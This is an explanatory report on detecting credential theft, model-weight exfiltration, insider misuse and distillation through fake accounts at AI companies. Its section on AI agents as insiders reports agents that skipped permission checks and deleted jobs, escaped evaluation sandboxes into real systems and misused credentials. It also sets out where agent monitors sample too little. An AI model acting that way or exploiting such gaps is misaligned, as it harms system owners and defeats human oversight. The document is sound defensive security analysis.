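Combining signals is the most promising reply to the base-rate argument. Suppose the endpoint adds a second detector that also catches 99% of hijacked sessions and flags 0.1% of legitimate ones, and that the two detectors make their mistakes independently. If the provider acts only when both raise an alarm, it catches 98% of hijacked sessions (0.99 × 0.99) and flags one in a million legitimate ones (0.001 × 0.001). That leaves about 10 true alarms and 10 false ones a day, which raises the share of true alarms from 0.1% to about half.

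This result depends almost entirely on the detectors raising false alarms independently. A customer who moves to a new cloud region changes address, network operator and round-trip time at once, and may set off detectors for all three. The table shows what happens if a legitimate session that sets off the first detector becomes more likely to set off the second, while each detector on its own still flags 0.1% of legitimate sessions.

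| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second repeats | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.2% |

In the third row, a correlation of only about 0.1 between the two detectors' false alarms removes most of the benefit. The risk score also assumes independence, so it has the same weakness.

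Requiring two alarms also lowers the detection rate when the detectors are imperfect. If two independent detectors each catch 77% of attacks, the rate for compromised accounts at LinkedIn, both would flag only 59%.

It therefore helps to choose signals that fail for different reasons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combined a classifier that reads the text of a conversation with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activations. The two seemed to pick up different evidence, and the combination resisted attacks better than either did alone. The finished system flagged 0.05% of conversations in a trial on Anthropic's production traffic. It looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, rather than stolen accounts, but even that low rate would produce 5,000 flags a day at the example endpoint.

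### Evidence that builds up

Axelsson conceded that the argument is weaker against a masquerader, an intruder who works under somebody else's identity, because a masquerader leaves traces in many records. Suppose each request in a hijacked session is one that a thief is twice as likely to make as the owner. One such request is weak evidence, but ten multiply the odds of a thief by about 1,000, and twenty multiply them by about a million, enough to raise odds of one in a million to even.

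Requests in one session are seldom independent, however. A customer who starts a new project may send twenty unusual requests for a single reason, and together they should count for little more than one. Repeated checking also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a detector has a 0.1% false-alarm rate per check and checks each session 100 times, it will flag up to 9.5% of legitimate sessions at least once. The provider should therefore set the threshold for whole sessions.

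Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) took roughly this approach in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using a probe that keeps a running memory of the session so that each score also reflects earlier messages. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of deliberately difficult harmless sessions. In sessions held back for testing, it detected 93% of harmful passages, compared with 73% for a separate language model that read the text. If ordinary traffic were as difficult as those harmless sessions, a 5% rate would mean 500,000 false alarms a day at the endpoint, so flags from a probe like this need a second check before anyone acts on them.

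*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which allow evidence to build up before anyone responds, because acting on every signal is expensive when few users are attackers. Waiting suits an endpoint better than a weight store, where a thief could finish copying the file before the wait is over.

### Cheap screens and careful review

A provider can also run a fast detector on all traffic and send only the suspicious traffic to a slower, more accurate one. In an earlier version of Cunningham and colleagues' system, a small classifier checked all traffic and passed on about 10%. The first stage can tolerate many false alarms because they don't block anyone. At the example endpoint, a language model could review the 10,000 daily alarms. If it cleared 99% of the false ones, people would have 100 left to examine, which would take about 25 hours.

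As in the two-signal calculation, the reviewer's mistakes have to differ from the screen's, and they may not. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) found that language models flagged a lot of harmless activity in computer logs, apparently because they were sensitive to odd names and high volumes. A baseline built on rarity and volume would send them cases with those same features.

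Attacks that the first stage misses are never reviewed. Kisielewicz and colleagues measured this by leaving one family of web attacks at a time out of the training data. One trained detector, allowed to send 5% of harmless requests to review, caught nearly all attempts to reach forbidden files when its training included that kind of attack, but only 50% to 81%, depending on the training run, when it didn't. Two general-purpose commercial models sent at least 97.6% of every family to review, though their own training may have included these well-known attacks. One of them also sent on 97% of harmless requests that the researchers had padded with meaningless parameters. An attacker could overload the reviewers with such requests and hide a real attack among them.

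### Signatures of known attacks

A signature describes a particular attack, such as a piece of malicious code or a sequence of commands. It can have a very low false-alarm rate because it matches something harmful, not merely something rare. Axelsson found that the best signature-based detector in a large US military evaluation came close to the required performance. But detection rates in that evaluation fell sharply for new attacks.

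The experts in Bollinger and colleagues' 2026 interviews had mixed views on anomaly detection. An AI security engineer who had spent years trying to flag abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically said "we never really succeeded at that", and that human-written signatures had worked better. An AI safety researcher thought anomaly detection was the best available approach to previously unseen threats, but conceded that a sufficiently advanced AI system could blend in. These are individual opinions, and the study did not test either method. The two views are compatible, since the engineer was describing results against mostly familiar attacks and the researcher was discussing unfamiliar ones.

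*Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* combines anomaly detection with classification. An anomaly detector finds odd activity, experts write rules for the attacks they recognise in it, and a classifier trained on the results sets aside activity it can't identify. When the researchers withheld one type of simulated attack from training, the classifier set aside 93% of cases in which an intruder explored the network, but it dismissed 83% of slow, quiet intrusions as expected activity. When an intruder quietly used a stolen credential, it dismissed 30% of cases and mistook 40% for another kind of attack.

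## Detecting unusual access to model weights

A weight store receives so few requests that one analyst can check its false alarms, as the earlier example showed. How useful its alarms are depends on how much a theft would differ from everyday reads of the weights.

### What normally reads the weights

Few people need to open the weight files. RAND's 2024 study of weight security suggests that a company defending itself against criminal syndicates and its own staff should let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output, 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 make full copies. Some of the experts RAND interviewed insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell sharply, perhaps to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or unworkable.

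Programs read the weights far more often than people do. A training job that crashes reloads the latest checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. An evaluation job loads a checkpoint to test what the model can do, and every group of servers that answers customers loads a full copy before its first reply. Suppose a company starts 600 such groups a day as demand rises and falls, each with a one-terabyte model. The storage system sends out 600 terabytes a day, and a thief who makes one more copy adds less than 0.2% to that total.

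A program that runs a model has to load all of its weights, which is unusual for a valuable file. An employee who downloads an entire customer database, by contrast, looks suspicious because ordinary work needs only a few records at a time.

Research tools make the problem worse. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying how they work needs full access to the weights. To put these tools behind a narrower interface, a developer would have to change how its researchers work.

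### Signals that carry over from login scoring

Some features of a login are also useful at a weight store, but often only for people or only for programs. The entries here are judgements.

| Signal | Access by a person | Access by a job |
|---|---|---|
| New device or machine | Strong, since staff use few devices | Weak if the cluster adds machines every day |
| Caller that has never read weights | Strong | Strong |
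| Odd hour | Weak, especially before a deadline | Useful only for scheduled jobs |
| First access to a checkpoint | Useful, except just after its release | Useful for customer-facing servers, which need only released models |
| Amount read | Useful, since few people copy whole files | None, since every job reads everything |

A new caller is probably the best of these signals. Only a limited set of programs should load weights, and most of them are regular scripted jobs. If a reporting tool requests a checkpoint for the first time, an analyst can ask the tool's owner why. A caller's first access to a particular checkpoint is a noisier signal, because every caller is new to a checkpoint when it is released. It is more informative when the checkpoint is old and no project has used it for months.

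A weight store has so few human users that it can require strong proof of identity every time, not only for risky logins. For a company that wants protection from professional but opportunistic attackers, RAND recommends that staff use a hardware security key for every sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since they last used it. Anthropic states in its February 2026 Risk Report that privileged cloud accounts must reauthenticate every hour. If everyone already gives the strongest available proof, a high risk score can't trigger a stronger check, but the system can still hold the request and alert an analyst.

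Fixed rules also replace some risk scoring. At Anthropic, only approved, company-managed devices can log in to systems containing weights, so a new laptop that hasn't been approved is blocked whatever its risk score. Sensitive systems also reject privileged operations from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

To protect against state-backed groups, RAND goes further and asks the company to match every communication with the weight store to one of a small set of well-understood uses. Anything else raises an alert, and staff either add it to the set or treat it as a breach. This matching is practical only because the company controls the software on both ends. Staff don't have to estimate how probable an event is. The first weeks would probably produce many alerts about forgotten but harmless tools.

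A honeypot needs no baseline. The security team places a fake copy of the weights where no employee or job has a reason to look, and any attempt to open it raises an alarm. The false-alarm rate should be close to zero, but the alarm will catch only thieves who find the fake and mistake it for the real weights. RAND recommends honeypots, among other measures, but notes that many experts think they don't work.

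### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

RAND lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get closer to the weights, in nine categories. Only four involve compromising existing credentials, which login scoring was designed to catch. Five involve recruiting, pressuring or planting people, and seven involve physical access to equipment. The others include exploiting software flaws, tampering with supplies and finding forgotten copies in less secure places. Strong protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another, and even a perfect risk score would not address most of these vectors.

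The study then defines five security levels according to the attackers a system should be able to stop. Each level includes the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some controls on access, monitoring and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A log of which account opened the weights and when |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, hardware security keys, tracking of all copies |
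| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces, approval by several people, anomaly detection, an insider threat programme |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, alerts for every unfamiliar communication |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on an isolated network or in special tamper-resistant hardware, no one working with them alone |

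Insiders first appear at level 3, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a level 2 system. In 2024, RAND considered that level 5 could not yet be achieved. The experts largely agreed on the controls for the first two levels but disagreed more at each higher level. Some thought the level 3 controls would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

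*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapts the framework to research know-how, with 44 attack vectors and its own five levels. An employee can give away an important technique in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Weights are harder to leak this way because a terabyte of data is too much to memorise.

### Why outgoing traffic can be a better signal than habit

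A thief who wants to run the model elsewhere has to move the weights off the company's network. A limit on outgoing data can lengthen that transfer from hours to months. One terabyte of weights, or eight trillion bits, takes about 2.2 hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second, 9 days at 10 megabits per second and 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

An intruder can't evade a limit on outbound data by imitating a legitimate user. Even if they log in at an employee's usual hour from the employee's own laptop, the weights file is just as large. The same limit applies to a researcher, a nightly job and a coding agent, and it works on an account's first day, before it has any history. A job that loads weights inside the cluster may read a terabyte, but it normally has no reason to send a terabyte out.

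The limit also gives defenders time. The amount lost is the outgoing speed multiplied by the time until somebody stops the transfer. If the security team needs five days to notice and respond, a thief limited to 1 megabit per second gets 54 gigabytes, or about 5% of a one-terabyte model. At 1 gigabit per second, the thief would have the whole model in just over two hours.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its limits on how fast data can leave the network as "preliminary" and more experimental than the company's other controls. AI Safety Level 3 protections apply to models that could seriously help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic hoped eventually to make the limits low enough that a thief would struggle to remove the weights before being detected, even after breaking into much of the network. To set the limits, its engineers had to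 find out what data was leaving and why, which Anthropic says also improved detection.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reported that the company's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, so engineers have to permit each connection that a job needs. This is stricter than measuring the total volume of outgoing data, because a transfer to a destination that hasn't been permitted fails whatever its size.

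Companies still have legitimate reasons to move whole models, for example when they open a new data centre. In Canale's simulated company, nightly backups made large transfers look ordinary and hid most of the attacks that copied data between sites. RAND therefore wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve each full copy in advance. The monitoring system can then compare large transfers with a short list of approved ones instead of past volumes.

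### How a thief might stay below the limit

A thief may not need the whole file. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which makes the copy a quarter of the size. Many models are also divided into parts, only some of which are used for each word, and a quarter of such a model might be dangerous on its own. RAND recommends setting limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are.

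| Outgoing speed | Full copy, 1,000 GB | 4-bit copy, 250 GB | RAND's safety margin, 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 33 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 2.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 23 days | 9 days |

With the safety margin, even 1 megabit per second may be too fast. To make sending 100 gigabytes take a year, the company would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 25 kilobits per second, which is slower than a late-1990s modem.

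RAND's own examples are in this range. For researchers who may run any code on the weights, RAND suggests a secure environment that limits total output, for instance to less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. One example is a server that can return 400 kilobytes an hour, or 3.5 gigabytes a year. Researchers can still upload as much code and data as they like, and they mostly need short results back, such as a table of test scores.

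A limit on each person is much weaker than a limit on the total. RAND also suggests a quota of 1 gigabyte a month per researcher, for at most 50 accounts. One dishonest researcher would need about 21 years to remove a 4-bit copy of a one-terabyte model. An attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need five months. If every researcher used the full quota, 600 gigabytes a year would leave the server, 60 times what the 1% limit allows for a model of that size. A company that adopted the quota would still need a separate limit on the total.

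A site that serves customers can't cut its outgoing traffic to almost nothing, because it has to send replies. Suppose each of the 10 million daily sessions in the endpoint example returns 12 kilobytes of text, or roughly 2,000 words. That is 120 gigabytes a day, an average of 11 megabits per second. A thief who could disguise stolen data as a tenth of this traffic would remove 100 gigabytes in about eight days and a full copy in 83. Traffic volume is then a weak sign of theft, so the company has to check the content instead. RAND suggests restricting the interface to text and watching for large amounts of output that no human could read.

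This may explain why the experts argued so heatedly about output limits. Some told RAND that the limits were incredibly useful and would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others considered them ineffective and very harmful to it. Both groups could be right about different servers, since a limit that suits a research server would shut down a customer-facing one.

Network limits also do not prevent physical theft. A thief inside the building can copy the weights onto a pocket-sized drive that holds several terabytes, without sending anything through the monitored connections. To counter this, RAND recommends locked data centres and regular searches for unauthorised devices at level 3, and a ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks near the weights at level 4. The company also has to know where all its copies are, because a well-guarded main store is of little use if a researcher left a checkpoint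 on an ordinary server with an open connection to the internet.

### Two-person approval

Many companies require a second employee to approve risky actions, so that a single stolen account or dishonest person can't carry them out alone. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs access to weights has to authenticate with a physical security key and give a reason. A second person then approves the request, and the permission expires after a limited time.

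The approvals also help with detection because the log records who requested the weights, why, and for how long. An analyst can then compare the access with the stated reason instead of with the employee's habits. If a researcher gets two hours to run a safety test and the session copies the checkpoint to another storage area, that is suspicious even if the researcher works with checkpoints every day. Access without any approval is a clear violation. Short permissions also mean fewer accounts to watch at any moment.

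Nobody can approve every read by every job. With 600 server groups starting each day, an approver who spent two minutes on each would need 20 hours. People can instead review the code that loads the weights. At level 3, RAND calls for at least two people to approve changes to such code. Level 4 adds a waiting period of, for example, 24 hours, so that an attacker who takes over several employees' devices can't propose and approve a malicious change overnight.

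Two-person approval depends on the second person being honest, attentive and able to judge the request. Even an attentive colleague may accept an insider's plausible reason. The control works best for rare requests, such as making a full copy of the weights, and worst where access is part of someone's daily work.

### Authorised insiders

An insider authorised to use the weights is the hardest person to detect because they use their usual credential, device and desk. They can also shift the behavioural baseline by opening slightly more files each month.

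RAND's experts judged that a capable criminal group has a 60% to 80% chance of successfully using bribery or extortion against a technology company with only basic security. For the most capable states, they put the chance above 80%. These figures are rough averages of opinion, and success means getting closer to the weights, not necessarily stealing them.

Access logs are only one source of evidence about insiders. RAND cites a US Defense Department study which found that, in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking information, people had noticed worrying behaviour, or changes in behaviour, before the arrest. RAND's level 3 insider programme therefore includes background checks, further screening every six months for those with access, and training in how to report concerns. The company also tells employees that it monitors their use of the weights, to deter them. In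 the other 60% or so of cases, colleagues apparently noticed nothing, so a company that relied only on their reports would have missed those insiders.

Anthropic calls insiders "basic" if they have no access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated" if they have lasting access or can request it temporarily. The distinction depends only on access, not skill, so a careless engineer with the right permission counts as sophisticated. Anthropic's level 3 protections are meant to stop basic insiders, and sophisticated insiders are out of scope.

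Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report still excludes sophisticated insiders and says that defending against them would require more security than the company had achieved. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is, says the next report continued to exclude both these insiders and states using new chains of software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer met that standard. The company lists ten controls on weights in that report, including limits on outgoing data, two-person approval and anomaly detection, but redacted its caveats on six of them. Outsiders therefore can't judge how well the controls would work against an insider.

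Anthropic has been reducing the number of potential insiders through a company-wide effort that began in April 2026. It cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, expanded monitoring on individual machines, and temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Removing unnecessary access is probably more reliable than detecting its misuse, because an account that can't open the weights doesn't need a behavioural baseline.

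Misuse by authorised people can come to light without any detector. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had obtained an API key and used models beyond their assigned work. The contractors had access for about two weeks to one of these models, Mythos Preview, which was among Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic closed the gap the day it learned of it. The contractors could query the models but did not take any weights.

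### When the insider is an AI agent

AI developers now give agents credentials for internal work, so an agent can misuse legitimate access much as an employee can. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that organisations should treat agents in sensitive positions as potential insiders. Their memo is about US government agencies and contractors, but the argument also applies to AI companies. Official definitions of insider risk require authorised access and harmful actions, but not intent to harm. An agent with access to important systems can meet this definition by making a mistake or pursuing a goal nobody gave it. However, many insider programmes refer to "a person" or "personnel" and may not cover software.

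The paper recommends testing agents in realistic situations before giving them access, monitoring them continuously, and adding controls that limit the damage if testing and monitoring both fail. It also recommends that organisations decide in advance which behaviour would lead them to revoke an agent's access. Its strongest examples of misconduct, such as sabotage and attempts by models to copy themselves, come mostly from research settings, and it acknowledges that models may not behave this way in ordinary use.

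Agents differ from people in ways that matter for detection, although Pistillo and colleagues call the risk from agents "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk posed by people. A company can run an agent through thousands of test situations and record everything it does, which it could never do with an employee. But a flaw in a model is present in every copy, whereas an employee's misconduct is usually one person's doing, so comparing an agent with its peers would not reveal the flaw.

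Anthropic has used other models to monitor its coding agents. In February 2026, a supervising model checked at least 10% of code changes and commands for more than 90% of employees. It flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. In a pilot test, the supervising model detected 91% of 187 artificial attacks, and at least 98% of those in two other sets, which were simpler or externally written. Anthropic did not test the later filter, so the whole system's detection rate could be lower.

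Employees also review some agents' commands before they run. Anthropic considers this check weak, because nearly all commands are harmless and people stop paying attention. Most users also let the agent make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

By August, sampling rates varied widely. According to rud.is, one monitor covered all extended-reasoning outputs from common agent software. Another monitor, which also had access to the agent's instructions, covered only a sample. The table shows the probability that this sample would include at least one harmful action if each action were sampled independently.

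| Kind of traffic | Share sampled | Chance of seeing a single harmful action | Chance of seeing at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 25% | Nearly 100% |
| Other internal requests that use tools | 0.2% | 0.2% | 18% |
| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2% |

Sampling works reasonably well against an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but not against one that does serious damage in a single step, such as copying a checkpoint to the wrong place. Later that month, Anthropic announced that it had extended this monitoring to most other internal agent use of its leading models, so these gaps may now be smaller. The monitor also reads transcripts only after the event, so it can't stop a transfer in progress.

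In one incident in the August report, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but rud.is points out there is no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. A behavioural baseline could not have helped, because it would have needed the missing logs.

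Agents have also reached systems outside the companies that were testing them. OpenAI disclosed in summer 2026 that its models had escaped from a sealed environment during an evaluation. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem*, Schuett (2026) describes an accidental intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and warns that agents can improvise and act with legitimate credentials. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to investigate its own tests, and it found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems after a mistake in an outside partner's test environment left them connected to the internet.

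Anthropic attributes its incidents partly to poor containment and partly to the models, which were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models may also have explained away evidence that the systems they reached were real. Anthropic's internal security did not contribute to these incidents, but the company now lists its own models breaking out of its systems among the risks it must prepare for. A new monitor for tests blocks an action before it runs if the model seems to be trying to escape, then ends the task and alerts a person. For weights, blocking an action beforehand is much better than reviewing it the next day.

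An agent may also misuse a credential during ordinary work. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely used login credentials in ways the user had not intended. A company can look for such cases without knowing an agent's habits if it records which credentials it issued for each task. An agent that uses any other credential has broken a rule, even if its requests look normal.

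## Stolen API keys and accounts opened under false identities

An endpoint's provider has no record of which credentials its customers' programs should be using, so it has to judge from outside the customers' systems whether the right people are using an account. When an API key is stolen, the provider can compare its current use with the customer's earlier legitimate use, but an account opened under a false identity has no legitimate history to compare against.

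### When a thief departs from the owner's habits

Three software developers in Mexico normally spent about $180 a month on Google's services. Over two days in February 2026, somebody used their API key to run up $82,314 in charges, mostly on Gemini 3 Pro image and text models, according to Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. That is nearly 7,000 times their usual rate of spending. One of the developers described the theft on Reddit, and Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* says the bill would bankrupt their company if Google insisted on payment.

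The change was even sharper at a family tyre shop in Brazil. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, a post on Google's developer forum, the person who runs the shop's website says the bill had always been around $44 a month. On 10 June 2026, Google charged the shop's card $7,500 within one hour, about 14 years of normal bills. The shop had created the key in 2021 to show maps on its public website. When it enabled Gemini for a small internal tool in late 2025, the old key gained access to Gemini too. After years of map requests, the key began calling an AI model. This was a first call to a new function, which the baselines in Canale's simulation caught every time.

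Even a crude cap at ten times the usual monthly bill would have stopped the tyre shop's losses after about four minutes and the developers' after about an hour, if the charges built up evenly. The same cap would cut off an honest company whose product suddenly became popular, and Google seems to worry more about that. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) reported that several customers had received bills for tens of thousands of dollars. Google reimbursed the two who spoke on the record but kept its policy of raising spending limits automatically. If higher spending triggers the increase, a thief can raise the limit by spending more.

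These cases became news because the bills were enormous. If a thief adds $5 a day to a company's usual $500, the company may never notice.

Some thieves resell access instead of using it themselves. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group it calls Storm-2139, which collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources. Some members wrote the tools, others adapted them and sold access, and the buyers generated images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. A tip to Microsoft's lawyers described a relay with more than 3,500 users. Microsoft sued, obtained a court order to seize one of the group's websites, and named four defendants, whom it places in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

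ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services* reports that Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that customers' keys were being used to generate illicit content, then found that the keys had been stolen. Microsoft apparently noticed the content first, not a change in the customers' behaviour. Checking the network address might not have helped much either. Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) places one end of the group's connection at an Amazon cloud address in Virginia, and business customers commonly run software from such addresses.

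Checking content doesn't catch every thief, however. The complaint also lists three users, apparently in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who allegedly gained access unlawfully but don't seem to have generated anything that broke Microsoft's content rules. A filter for harmful images would not have flagged them, so usage that differed from the key owner's normal pattern would have been one of the few available signs of theft.

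The provider has to notice that departure early. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks. By the third week, a baseline built on the previous 14 days would have covered only days when they had the key. It would have included their requests as well as the owner's, so theirs would no longer have looked new.

### One score, two accounts

Two hypothetical accounts send the same traffic on the same day, each making more than 500 requests to an expensive model through one relay's network. The first belongs to a small firm that had always sent a few dozen requests a day to a cheap model from its own network, until a thief stole its key that morning. The second belongs to a fraudster who opened it two months earlier and has sent this same traffic almost every day since.

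The table applies the risk score to both cases, using invented figures. Each ratio is a feature's share among all customers divided by its share in the account's own history. As before, a feature that the account has never shown gets a small share instead of zero.

| Feature of today's traffic | All customers | Stolen key's past | Ratio | False account's past | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The relay's network | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 95% | 0.005 |
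| The expensive model | 10% | 0.5% | 20 | 90% | 0.11 |
| More than 500 requests in a day | 5% | 0.5% | 10 | 80% | 0.06 |
| Product of the ratios | | | 1,000 | | 0.00004 |

The stolen key scores about 27 million times as high as the false account for identical behaviour. Both scores are calculated correctly. They measure whether someone other than the usual user is using the account, and the false account's usual user is the fraudster. If the fraudster lent the account to a student who asked a cheap model three questions from home, its score would rise sharply.

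A new account has no history on its first day, so the provider can only compare it with other customers. That comparison soon becomes less useful if the provider blends in the account's own history. With the formula from *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data*, in which an account's own history counts for half after three days, the relay's network has a ratio of 1 on the first day, which is neutral. After three days of uninterrupted abuse, the ratio is about 0.01, which counts as evidence of innocence.

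The provider could ignore the account's own history and compare the account only with other new customers. This would flag the false account's network and volume, but also an honest start-up whose product gets heavy traffic at launch.

### What Anthropic reported about distillation

The largest disclosed abuse of false accounts is distillation, and most of the numbers come from Anthropic. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese AI developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

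By September, Anthropic had found further campaigns by seven Chinese developers. It attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than nine times the February total for all three companies. Moonshot accounted for over 23 million in the same months, and DeepSeek for 12.1 million in two weeks of July.

For a system that scores accounts one at a time, the average per account matters more than the total. The last column assumes each campaign spread its traffic evenly over its accounts.

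| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its daily peak | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

The shop's nightly job in the earlier examples sends 1,000 requests, so even on their busiest day, Alibaba's accounts would each have looked less active than that one legitimate script. Moonshot's accounts averaged fewer requests than an office worker who uses a chatbot a few times an hour. Any volume limit low enough to catch these accounts would also have blocked legitimate customers.

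Reading individual requests would also have had limited success. Anthropic says the Moonshot traffic in the table came from Moonshot's own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Moonshot forwarded their requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers. Much of this traffic presumably came from people doing real work, with nothing odd about any single request.

Even a sudden change in an account's behaviour can have an innocent explanation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers also rush to try new models, so a detector based on each account's choice of model would have flagged accounts across the customer base that day.

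### How far outsiders can check the accusations

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns with high confidence, using IP addresses, request metadata, the infrastructure behind the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Outsiders can't inspect most of this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it argued in its February post that distillation strengthens the case for US limits on chip exports. Austin Horng-En Wang, a political scientist at RAND, suggested that Anthropic timed the disclosure to build a case against Chinese companies acquiring more chips, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

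Other US developers have reported similar attacks. According to Anthropic, OpenAI has drawn attention to them since early 2025, and Google published a tracker of such threats in 2026. But the counts of accounts and exchanges above come from Anthropic's own records.

Anthropic complains that the three companies distilled Claude through fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its policy of not selling access in China. It doesn't object to distillation itself, and acknowledged in its February post that AI developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones.

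To enforce such a policy, a provider has to recognise the customers it wants to exclude under names they have invented.

### Bans and identity checks

Banning accounts one at a time achieves little against an operator who has thousands. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba had used, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Anthropic therefore tries to link suspicious accounts to a specific organisation and act against all of them together.

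Banning accounts quickly also limits how much they can extract. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, some less than two hours after an attack began, according to 许's article *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, an average account would complete about 70 exchanges in two hours, compared with nearly 26,000 in a month.

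Anthropic can also require users to verify their identity if it detects signs that they are reselling access or using Claude from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. An account that has looked like a relay since it opened can trigger this form of step-up authentication, even if its behaviour hasn't changed.

Identity checks and fast bans reinforce each other because both raise the cost per request. Suppose a relay has to spend $50 on every account that passes a check. If the account sends 860 requests a day for a month, the check adds about 0.2 cents to each request. If Anthropic bans the account after two hours, the check adds about 70 cents. Moonshot's accounts averaged 56 requests each over the ten days, so the same $50 would have added about 90 cents per request. Spreading traffic thinly across accounts makes a campaign hard to catch by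 volume, but the campaign then needs many more identities to collect the same amount of data.

Checking the account holder doesn't identify everyone who ends up with the data. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had obtained them from apps and routing services that logged their users' exchanges. Both the user and the company that held the account could have been genuine, while the buyer never appeared in Anthropic's records.

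### What detection achieved and what limits on output achieved

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says early evidence suggests that new methods have cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same result as a 10- to 100-fold drop in reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while working out its answer. The figure therefore doesn't mean that Anthropic now catches 90 to 99% of false accounts, or that distillers collect that much less of Claude's ordinary output.

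Distillers want the reasoning because it makes better training material than the answers alone. In tests that 许 reports, a model trained on Claude's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries solved 71.8%. The summaries clearly still have value, but without a score for the same model before distillation, we can't tell how much they taught it.

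Some of Anthropic's measures limit what any account can obtain. Claude gives customers a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. API accounts created after 31 August 2026 can't edit earlier parts of a conversation with Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning that Sonnet 5.5 produced for it. These limits work against a false account even if Anthropic never recognises it as false, just as a limit on outgoing data slows an intruder who looks exactly like an employee.

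A two-stage classifier blocks requests that try to obtain the protected reasoning. It examines each request rather than the account's past behaviour, so it works just as well on an account's first day. Its reported false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, but that figure doesn't measure how many attempts get through.

Accounts with repeated blocked attempts face tighter usage limits. This measure uses the account's history but doesn't require a baseline of the customer's normal behaviour.

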